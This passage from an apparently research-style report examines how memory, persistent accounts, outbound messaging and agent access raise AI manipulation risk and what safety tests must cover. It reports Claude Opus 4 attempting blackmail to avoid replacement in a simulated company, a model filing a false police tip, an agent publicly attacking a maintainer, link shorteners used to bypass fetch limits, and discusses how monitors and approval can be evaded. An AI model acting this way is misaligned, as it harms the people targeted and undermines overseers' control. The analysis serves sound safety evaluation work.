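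A summary can do more harm than the conversation it came from, and Bensal and colleagues trace much of this effect to the step that extracts the summary. They simulated users discussing a misconception they held with an assistant, then counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full chat in its prompt, and 18%, 34% and 41% of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate stayed below 4% in every condition.

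The worst of the three, Mem0, tended to save what the user had said and drop the assistant's corrections. When the researchers replaced its notes with summaries that kept what both had said, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%. Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so even a small memory can change a model's answers.

In those tests the researchers fed each conversation into the memory system, whereas Mao and colleagues let the agent decide what to save. A user pressed a claim in a first chat, and a second chat began with no history except the agent's notes. Answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it had not. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already find convincing, so saving may not explain the whole gap. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note presented the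 claim as more authoritative than the user had presented it.

The comparison between frameworks is the most relevant result for claims about weights, because the same model failed at very different rates in each. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs under Hermes-Agent and 20.7% under OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed in 37.5% under Hermes-Agent and 76.2% under OpenClaw. A developer who tested either model in one framework would have learned little about how it behaved in the other. Weights also matter, since GPT-6-Sol failed in about 15% and 13% of runs, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. But a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate of the newer models.

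The highest published figure comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions where a stored belief should not have affected the answer. They searched for combinations of notes and questions that cause failures, and they counted a failure if any of three answers went wrong, so the 97% does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

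They also tested a remedy, which was to pass along only notes that closely resembled the question. Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A developer who filters memory this way prevents most of the harm but loses nearly all of the benefit.

### A product that changes without a release

An AI model's memory changes as people use it, without the release note or new version number that accompanies most product changes. It may be empty on the day of a safety test. A year later, it may hold details of the user's job, marriage and money worries, along with several hundred old conversations, even though the weights and code can be identical on both dates.

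The stored notes are part of the configuration *c* in the success rate *S*(*w*, *c*), so recording only whether memory is on or off leaves out part of *c*. A test with memory on but empty includes the feature but measures almost none of its effect. The fullest memory is not necessarily the most dangerous, because clutter can lower performance and old notes may contradict new ones. *S* could rise for six months and then fall, or keep rising. Jain and colleagues expect more mirroring of the user over longer periods, but their study lasted only two weeks.

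A user's stored memory can also grow suddenly. OpenAI says that if a user switches memory on after a period without it, ChatGPT may create memories from chats still in the history, and that chat history has no separate storage limit. Claude has an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants, so a new account can start with memories. Users can also change a setting to let Claude save topics such as health, religion and politics, which it does not save by default. A developer who tested only the default would not have tested memory of these topics, on which people may be easiest to hurt.

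### What a test would have to put in the memory

A test of a product with memory would need to fill the store with at least the following:

- Enough history to match the period that the claim covers. The students in the study by Jain and colleagues averaged about 34,000 tokens in two weeks, and the heaviest user reached 116,000. At that pace a year comes to roughly 900,000 tokens for the average student and 3 million for the heaviest.
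- Personal material of the kind a manipulator would use, including relationships, debts, fears and past decisions, with every optional category switched on.
- Beliefs that the user holds wrongly, along with the assistant's attempts to correct them. These should pass through the product's real extraction step, since hand-written notes would miss the loss of corrections that Bensal and colleagues found.
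- Traces of earlier attempts to influence the same person, showing what the model tried, how the person reacted and what remained to be done. Without these, the test covers tailoring but cannot show whether the model can resume an aim or learn from failure.

Testers would then repeat the attempt at several ages of memory, for instance empty, one month and one year.

Memory is difficult to include in a manipulation study because it has to describe the actual participant. Invented notes about a fictional user are good enough for a sycophancy benchmark, where only the model's answer counts, but they can't show whether a real participant gives way, because the model would be tailoring its appeal to somebody else. One solution is to have participants build up a history first, as Jain and colleagues did. They paid each student $75 for two weeks of history, and at that rate the 10,101 participants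 in Google DeepMind's manipulation studies would have cost about $760,000. Another is to recruit people who already use the product and will let researchers use their stored memories. This is technically feasible because Anthropic includes memory in its data exports, but an ethics board would ask hard questions about an experiment that uses people's real secrets to manipulate them.

The test needs a third group, in addition to participants whose model has an empty memory and those whose model has notes about them. In this group, the model would have notes about a different participant. If these people give in to the model as often as those whose own notes are in the prompt, the effect of memory comes from the extra text, and the personal knowledge adds nothing.

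## Persistent accounts and repeated contact

Stored notes about a person are useful only if the system can recognise her when she returns, usually by her login. Her account is persistent, meaning that it lasts from one conversation to the next. A model can also have a persistent account of its own, such as an email address, a forum username or a named character in an app, which lets people recognise the model and decide how far to trust it.

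### How accounts differ from memory

Suppose the woman with the savings switches memory off, so the model starts every chat without notes from earlier ones. She still remembers that it gave her good advice about a tax form in March, and in May she may believe what it says about a fund for that reason. She may also have got into the habit of asking it first, and deleting the product's notes would not remove that habit or her trust.

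The model's own account can influence people who have never spoken to it. On a forum, readers may give more weight to a username with three years of sensible posts than to one created this morning. The model can benefit from that reputation even if it can't access its earlier posts.

When a company puts a new model behind an existing product name, users may also extend to it the trust that the old model earned. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, surveyed more than 4,000 users and found that heavy users reported slightly more distress than others at changes in the model's voice or personality. At least some of them seem to have been attached to the persona. Testing the new model only on people who have never used the product misses any effect of this existing trust.

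Evidence about AI-run accounts is thin. In one field experiment, researchers ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, without disclosing that an AI wrote the comments. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own abstract, cites the concern that malicious actors could use such systems to manipulate public opinion. The experiment stopped after an ethical backlash, and the forum's moderators later released the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses how the accounts presented identities and signalled authority. Such an analysis can show which tactics the accounts used, but not whether an established account persuades better than a new one. Testing that would require posting the same arguments from both kinds of account.

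### A chance to try again

In a single anonymous chat, the model has one attempt to manipulate a stranger. If either the model or the person has a persistent account, the model can fail and try again days later.

How much repeated contact raises a model's chance of manipulating someone depends on why the first attempt failed. Suppose, with an invented number, that a model gets a password out of someone in 2% of conversations. If every conversation is an independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 conversations is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. But if 2% of people always give in and the rest never do, 20 conversations with each person succeed only with the same 2% as the first. Real people presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and a study that tests each participant only once cannot show where.

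The pass mark that Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, success in fewer than 0.1% of attempts, also needs an assumption about how often the model can try. An employee who talks to an assistant ten times a day gives it 1,000 opportunities in 100 working days. If the model tried every time, and each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 63%. The probability would be lower if the employee noticed repeated clumsy requests and reported them.

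Retries matter most when a person has to act only once, such as by handing over a password. Opinions, however, can shift a little with each contact, and researchers have tested this directly.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

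- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to net changes of 1 and 21 percentage points.

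The covert effect is small and could be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them has a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% interval would run from roughly −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow the interval, and dropouts would widen it. Even at 0.12, eight weeks of covert persuasion would have had a third of the effect of one open conversation.

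One likely reason is lack of exposure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Someone who never mentions the policy never receives the covert chatbot's message, however good its arguments are.

When the topic does come up, the AI may have too little space to make an argument. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of a conversation with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse than the others. One that supplied relevant facts without being told to persuade still reduced belief by 11.6 points. Roughly halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken the effect, but even the short conversations contained 588 words from the AI and about 18 separate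 claims. A passing remark in a chat about something else is unlikely to contain that much.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, so concealment itself is probably not the problem. Hiding the aim may make each argument more persuasive but leave the model fewer chances to argue.

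### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

The comparison between 1 and 21 points may favour the open conversation because that conversation came last. If the researchers measured opinions soon afterwards, its effect was fresh, while part of the covert effect had weeks to fade.

In the British political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left after a month, still far more than 1.

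Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model replied with evidence tailored to them. The three-round dialogue took an average of 8.4 minutes, according to Neuroscience News. A control group had a conversation about something unrelated. The dialogue about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

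*Science* has since published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows that a code-merging error had added to the published data. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026, which include 2,044 people with complete belief measurements and support the original findings. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Only the first of the two original studies, with 748 people after screening, included the follow-ups at ten days and two months, so the durability finding rests on a smaller group than the full sample.

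GPT-4 Turbo gave these people good reasons, so the result shows that persuasion can last but doesn't show that manipulation can. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on false beliefs. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, models that argued for a conspiracy theory substantially raised belief in it, but later corrections reversed the effect. A model with a persistent account might have the chance to respond to such corrections.

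Whether an AI argues for or against a person's existing views may also matter. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those beliefs had no detectable effect. The covert chatbot had little effect even though it argued against people's existing views, which this finding suggests is the easier direction.

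### What repetition adds

The covert trial measured only the total shift, not the accumulation formula's *d* (the effect of one contact) or *r* (the share of that effect that survives until the next contact). If the topic came up once a week, a total shift of 1 point implies that each contact moved opinion by about 0.24 points if *r* was 0.8, or about 0.15 points if *r* was 0.95. If the topic came up only once, just before the final survey, that one contact produced the whole shift.

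These possibilities imply different limits for a longer campaign. With weekly contact and *r* at 0.8, the total shift could not exceed about 1.2 points, and eight weeks would have produced most of it. With *r* at 0.95, the ceiling is about 3 points. If the effect fades at a constant rate, the month-long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests a weekly *r* of about 0.8 for political opinions. If the effect on conspiracy beliefs did not fade at all, *r* would be 1 and the formula would have no ceiling, although a person's belief cannot fall below zero.

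The trial is therefore good evidence against assuming that persistence multiplies influence. Eight weeks of access had less than a fifth of the effect of a single persuasive conversation. A developer who adds user accounts to a chat product should not simply multiply the result of an earlier test by the expected number of conversations.

Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* from the apparent lack of AI persuasion outside studies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in single conversations, but Tadepalli sees no evidence of comparable influence in the world. This absence is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since a small shift in public opinion could easily go unnoticed.

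Neither finding puts an upper limit on *S*, the success rate of the best available strategy. The covert trial tested one strategy, arguing quietly whenever the topic arose. A model could instead behave well for seven weeks and make its case openly in the eighth. Velez and colleagues answer that chatbots cannot force users into open persuasion, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. This reply is strong for politics but weaker for personal decisions, because the woman with the savings may well ask the assistant which fund to choose, and she is more likely to ask the longer she keeps her account.

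### Choices and relationships outside the trial

The trial's main results concern attitudes to an economic policy, and people usually lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. They may resist harder when their own money is at stake, so the effect on high-stakes choices could be even smaller. But the average shift in attitudes is a poor guide to the risk when manipulation needs to succeed only once. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that single conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, which is more relevant here than attitudes but still very different from handing over savings or a password.

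The three groups also leave out a model that adapts its strategy to each person. The covert chatbot was instructed to argue whenever the topic arose. A more capable manipulator might notice that statistics bore someone, drop the subject for a week and return with a story about their town. That would raise *d* from one contact to the next, but the formula assumes that *d* stays the same.

The trial also did not switch features on and off to see how they combine. None of its comparisons isolates the effect of adding memory to a user's account, or of also giving the chatbot a public persona or the ability to start conversations. If the effect of one feature depends on another, as in the invented investment campaign, a small effect from covert repetition does not show that combining the features is harmless.

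The trial shows that covert repetition does little, but it cannot show whether a familiar chatbot persuades better than an unfamiliar one. The people who had the open conversation had already been using an unmodified chatbot in the preceding weeks, so some of the 21 points may come from trust built up during that time. No group had the same conversation without that earlier use.

### Dependence and loneliness

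*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of how regular chatbot use affects loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who completed the study had been randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

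Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended on it more emotionally. The differences were small. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. The analysis controlled for earlier scores, but participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, and those having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. The average participant became slightly less lonely, but the study had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so the change may have had another cause, such as the holidays.

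The randomised comparisons are more reliable. At equal usage, people in both voice groups were less dependent than people in the text group, although this difference shrank with heavy use. People who had personal conversations were also less dependent than those who could talk about anything. A developer guessing from the product description could easily have been wrong about which version would foster the most dependence.

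The study provides little evidence about habit. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and this hardly changed over the four weeks. The researchers paid them $100 for completing the study and excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so people who lost interest were likely to drop out of the results.

The trial also did not test whether dependence makes people easier to manipulate. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it (0.13 points on the same scale), which makes the idea plausible. But the researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence could have produced the trust. Everyone had a persistent account, and Phang and colleagues report that memory was switched on throughout, so the trial cannot show what effect either feature had.

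### Averages and heavy users

The strongest effects may occur in a small group of users. Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, using automated classifiers to detect signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most users rarely showed any given sign, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. The signs became less frequent or stayed level over time for most users, but became more frequent for a small minority.

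An average shift of 1 point could likewise hide a much larger shift among the most attached users, who matter most when a harm requires only one victim, such as an employee with the right password. The covert trial would have had trouble detecting such a shift. If its groups were equal in size, the most attached tenth of each would contain about 105 people. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the effect of the open conversation was slightly smaller than that.

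A test of user accounts should therefore recruit additional heavy users and report their results separately. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could have all participants go through the same persuasive conversation, half with a chatbot they have used for two months and half with one that is new to them. Memory would have to be off in both groups, since the familiar chatbot would otherwise also have more information about its users.

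## Outbound messaging and agent access

The covert chatbot in the eight-week trial could argue its case only when the other person raised the topic. A product with outbound messaging can raise the topic itself, and one with agent access can affect people without talking to them.

### Answering and starting a contact

If a system only replies, people decide when to talk to it, and it can influence only those who open the app. Once it can message people first, the system (or whoever directs it) chooses whom to contact, when, and how many times.

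People are easier to sway at some times than at others. An assistant steering the woman towards the savings fund could write to her on the evening her pension statement arrives, when she is already worried about money. If it could only reply in a chat window, it would have to wait until she asked about savings.

Choosing the recipient may matter more. Suppose 2% of people would give up a password half the time if they received a certain message, and everyone else would ignore it. The message would work 1% of the time in a study with randomly chosen participants, but 10% of the time if the system could find a group in which 20% of people are susceptible. A test that assigns participants to the model therefore understates the danger of a product that picks its own targets. Testers could instead let the model choose whom to approach from a larger pool and calculate the success rate among those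 it chose.

Dassanayake and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving appropriately with others. A model with outbound messaging could search for vulnerable people to contact.

The model could also write to people who never signed up for the product. They have no settings page to switch it off, and they may not know that an AI is writing to them. A study that recruits only the product's users leaves them out. But a stranger's message is easy to ignore, and a spam filter may stop it before anyone reads it, so each unprompted message may well have less effect than a reply in a chat that the person opened.

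CC, Google's emailed morning briefing, is a cautious use of outbound messaging because its design fixes the recipient and the schedule, so the model mainly affects the briefing's content and wording. Unlike a chat window, CC can still reach users who have stopped opening Gemini. It is far more limited than an agent with an email account that can write to anyone at any hour, but a safety case that records outbound messaging only as on or off would treat the two alike.

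### What companion apps say when users leave

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, provide some of the best evidence on messages at a sensitive moment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how the apps reply when a user says goodbye, which signals that the user is about to leave. On three chatbot platforms, users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

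The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell from a fixed list. Two people judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something the user would miss or role-played physically holding them back.

Five of the apps sent manipulative replies to 37.4% of 1,000 goodbyes, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, sent none. No actual users took part in this part of the study, so it shows only what the apps send, although the paper's abstract calls the farewells "real". Every conversation used a new account or a fresh chat, so the replies did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

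To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six scripted replies, five of them manipulative. After the neutral reply, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie said it wanted to say "one more thing" before they left, participants sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four manipulative replies averaged 0.93 to 1.59 messages and 42 to 63 seconds.

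The curiosity hook kept people in the conversation by making them want to know what came next, and the more forceful replies did so partly by making them angry enough to answer back. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

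In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange and rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. A company that relies on complaints to detect manipulation could therefore miss the hook, the most effective of the five tactics.

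GPT-4 ran the conversation in every group, so the difference came from one scripted line. A product team could add such a line without changing the model's weights, and a test of the model alone would not include it.

Every group in the study received its reply at the same moment, so the experiment isolates the effect of wording and provides little evidence about timing. It shows that a well-chosen sentence can delay people who are trying to leave, but not that the same sentence would work less well earlier in the conversation.

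It also provides no direct evidence about unprompted messages. The participants had just written to Jessie and were waiting for an answer, whereas someone who receives a message the next day has to notice it and decide to open it. The outcome was about 80 extra seconds of chat, which is very different from a changed belief or a payment. A study of unprompted messages would randomly vary whether and at what hour the companion writes first, include a group it never contacts, and record how many people come back and what they do.

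### Routes other than argument

An agent with access to someone's mail, files or money can influence that person by changing their situation as well as by arguing. Changing the situation often takes less skill with words than arguing does.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe how an AI system inside a company might obtain compromising information about an employee to use as leverage, either by winning the employee's trust over many conversations or by piecing together what is public on the web. An agent that already reads the company's mail may find such information during its ordinary work. The agent could also try bribery, since a few ambitious employees might compromise security in return for extreme personal gain. Access to payments would make the offer more credible, but the agent could promise a future reward without it.

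An agent could also manipulate a person by changing what they see. If it sorts the woman's inbox, it could leave her bank's warning about the fund out of the morning summary. Every sentence of the summary could still be true. Dassanayake and colleagues call this implicit deception, because it creates a false belief by omitting contrary evidence. To detect it, a tester would have to compare the summary with the full inbox.

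The agent could also work through someone else. It might write to the woman's brother, who then recommends the fund in good faith. A company's employees might become convinced that the AI deserves moral consideration and sincerely argue for loosening its restrictions. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic describes simulated agents that steered a human coworker or coached a human proxy.

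Most of these routes combine access to information with a way to use it. An agent that can read an employee's mail but cannot contact anyone is unable to use what it learns as leverage. If an agent can write to anyone but knows nothing about them, it has to rely on persuasion.

A persuasion study in a chat window measures none of this. A claim that a model cannot manipulate people would also not cover blackmail if its definition of manipulation excludes coercion.

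### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic (2025) described a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails revealed that a new AI system would soon replace Claude, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In 84% of runs, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to expose the affair. To do this, Claude needed access to the emails, where it learned of the affair, and a way to send the threat.

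Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of repeated runs of one scenario, which the testers had designed so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The figure counts attempts rather than successes, and it does not measure how often the model would try blackmail in ordinary use.

Anthropic later ran similar experiments with other models. In one that Willison quotes, Claude Sonnet 3.6 oversaw all the email of the fictional company Summit Bridge. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

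Anthropic has since changed its safety training. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. That is good evidence that newer models are less willing to blackmail people in such scenarios. But an agent that reads the same emails still has the same leverage, so the result supports the argument that the models are trustworthy much more than the argument that they are unable to manipulate people.

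### A false tip to the police

Haiku 4.5 was also the model that contacted the Philadelphia police. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had it invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder and included a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

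The agent needed only a browser that could submit forms, not an email account or any private information. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip reached a real website but was marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the site's records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised the company for the delay.

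It is unclear whether this counts as attempted manipulation. The model made a false statement that could have misled an investigator, but it was completing a form as an exercise, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was pursuing a further goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world impact. The low impact is not evidence that the model cannot manipulate people, because the tip was marked as spam before anyone could judge whether it was convincing.

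### A hostile post about a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib. Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement and, after Shambaugh rejected it, replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. The post also accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

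The agent needed a GitHub account, where it could address Shambaugh directly, and a website to publish on. Its anonymous operator later came forward, and Longterm Wiki reproduces Shambaugh's summary of what the operator told him. The agent was an instance of OpenClaw, the same framework that Mao and colleagues tested for memory, and it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This setup protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

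It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. 404 Media calls it an "alleged AI agent" and points out that humans were clearly behind much of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The operator described the project as a social experiment, but outsiders cannot fully check that account.

Unlike the police tip, the post reached its target. It seems to have failed to change Shambaugh's decision, since there is no sign that it got the code accepted. But a public attack can damage someone's reputation whether or not he gives in. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. He reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the site admitted an AI tool had fabricated them. The agent did not plan this, but a published post can lead to further false statements that neither the agent nor its operator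 controls.

The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept the same accounts and website when the model changed. Each company could have tested its own model thoroughly without testing the system that Shambaugh encountered, and none saw enough of the agent's activity to notice a campaign spread across several companies' models.

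### Limits that remove an affordance and limits that only hinder it

Developers can restrict what an agent sends and does, but some restrictions are much stronger than others. A restriction removes an affordance if no model output can bring about the action; otherwise, it only makes the affordance harder to use. Removing an affordance eliminates every strategy that depends on it, so those strategies no longer contribute to the success rate *S*. If the affordance is only harder to use, they remain available but usually have a lower chance of success.

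| Limit | What it removes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected tool | Every action through that tool | The same action through another tool |
| Recipient list that the mail software enforces | Direct email to anyone not on the list | Any message to people on the list, who can pass it on |
| Rate cap | Messages beyond the cap | Every kind of message, in smaller numbers |
| Human approval before sending | Sending without a person's consent | Any message that the approver accepts |
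| Automatic filter | Nothing outright | Any action that the filter fails to recognise |
| Written instruction to the model | Nothing | Everything, if the model does not comply |

Written instructions are the weakest of these, even though they can look like firm rules. They failed in the police case because they didn't mention forms. Fortune reports a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes Claude Opus 4.6 sending emails without human permission. If the software had required a person's approval for those actions, the model could not have completed them alone.

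A recipient list removes an affordance as long as neither the model nor anyone it can influence can edit the list, but it covers only one channel. A list of permitted email addresses probably would not have stopped any of the three agents. A company assistant would normally be allowed to email the engineer, the police tip went through a web form, and the attack on Shambaugh appeared on a public website. To prevent the blackmail by removing an affordance, the company would have had to deny the agent access to the engineer's private correspondence.

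Tools that seem harmless can also carry messages. A tool that only fetches web pages still sends an outside server the requested address, which can contain text. Anthropic found Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A developer who claims that an agent cannot contact outsiders therefore has to check everything that leaves the system, including traffic not intended as a message.

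Rate caps reduce risk without blocking any kind of contact. Suppose each message has an independent 0.1% chance of getting someone to hand over a password. With a cap of 20 messages a day, the chance of at least one success in 30 days is about 45%. With a cap of 2 a day, it is about 6%. This reduction depends on the cap applying to the whole operation. If the cap applies to each account separately, an agent that can open new accounts can use them to send more messages.

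How much human approval helps depends on what happens after the approver catches a manipulative draft. Suppose an approver has a 95% chance of catching each manipulative draft, independently of the others. If the approver only deletes the drafts they catch and the agent keeps running, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 64%. If the first catch shuts the agent down, the chance falls to 5%, because a manipulative draft can get through only if the approver misses the first one.

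Approval also works poorly against some kinds of misuse and coercion. A fraudster who directs the agent is also the approver and will accept its manipulative messages. If the approver is the target of a threat, she receives the threat when she reads the draft. Even an honest and careful approver may see only a polite email and not know that the agent chose the recipient because of something it read in her files. Approvers would need to see why the agent is writing and what information it used, as well as the text.

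Automatic filters can check far more actions than a person could. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A similar filter could screen outgoing messages, but how much it lowered *S* would depend on how often it missed manipulative messages, including those written to get past it.

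Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic removed live web access from its internal evaluations after the police case. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. If Anthropic then restores access, harmful actions through the live web will no longer be impossible in these evaluations, only harder because of the monitoring.

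## What published manipulation tests have covered

The blackmail scenario and the false police tip involved agents that could act outside a chat window, but Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation only in a chat window.

### The Gemini 3 Pro test

In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical capability level for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur "over the course of interactions with the model" and reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

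The main evidence was a study of 610 people in Britain, recruited by the company through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the adversarial group, 421 people had a multi-turn conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to win them over to a set position and a list of optional manipulative tactics. The 189 people in the control group read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position on the topic. Everyone rated their opinion on a numerical scale before and after. The researchers also recorded whether people would donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

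On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's views or behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. It did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither model came near the alert threshold, which is set below the critical level and meant to give early warning.

Gemini 3 Pro could have been several percentage points more effective at changing minds than Gemini 2.5 Pro without the comparison detecting it. If 421 people talked to each model and about half of them changed their minds, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 10 points or more.

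The test also covered less than the threshold does. The threshold refers to "interactions" in the plural, which could include a year of chats in the Gemini app, but each participant had one conversation. Signing a petition is also much less serious than severe harm. To draw conclusions about severe harm from petition signatures, a safety case would need an argument about how many people the model could reach and what they might do at its urging.

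Google DeepMind also counted how often the models tried manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade, but the company saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. That result describes what the model writes and has little bearing on whether people would believe it.

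### Nine studies in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in March 2026, with nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). They divided participants about equally between flashcards and two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. Both versions had the same hidden goal, but only one had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other version's prompt prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone.

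In the finance studies, participants split an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one, and the model promoted one of the two. Participants could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means that talking to the model doubled the odds compared with reading the flashcards. These are the figures for the version with manipulative instructions:

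| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing belief or preference | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
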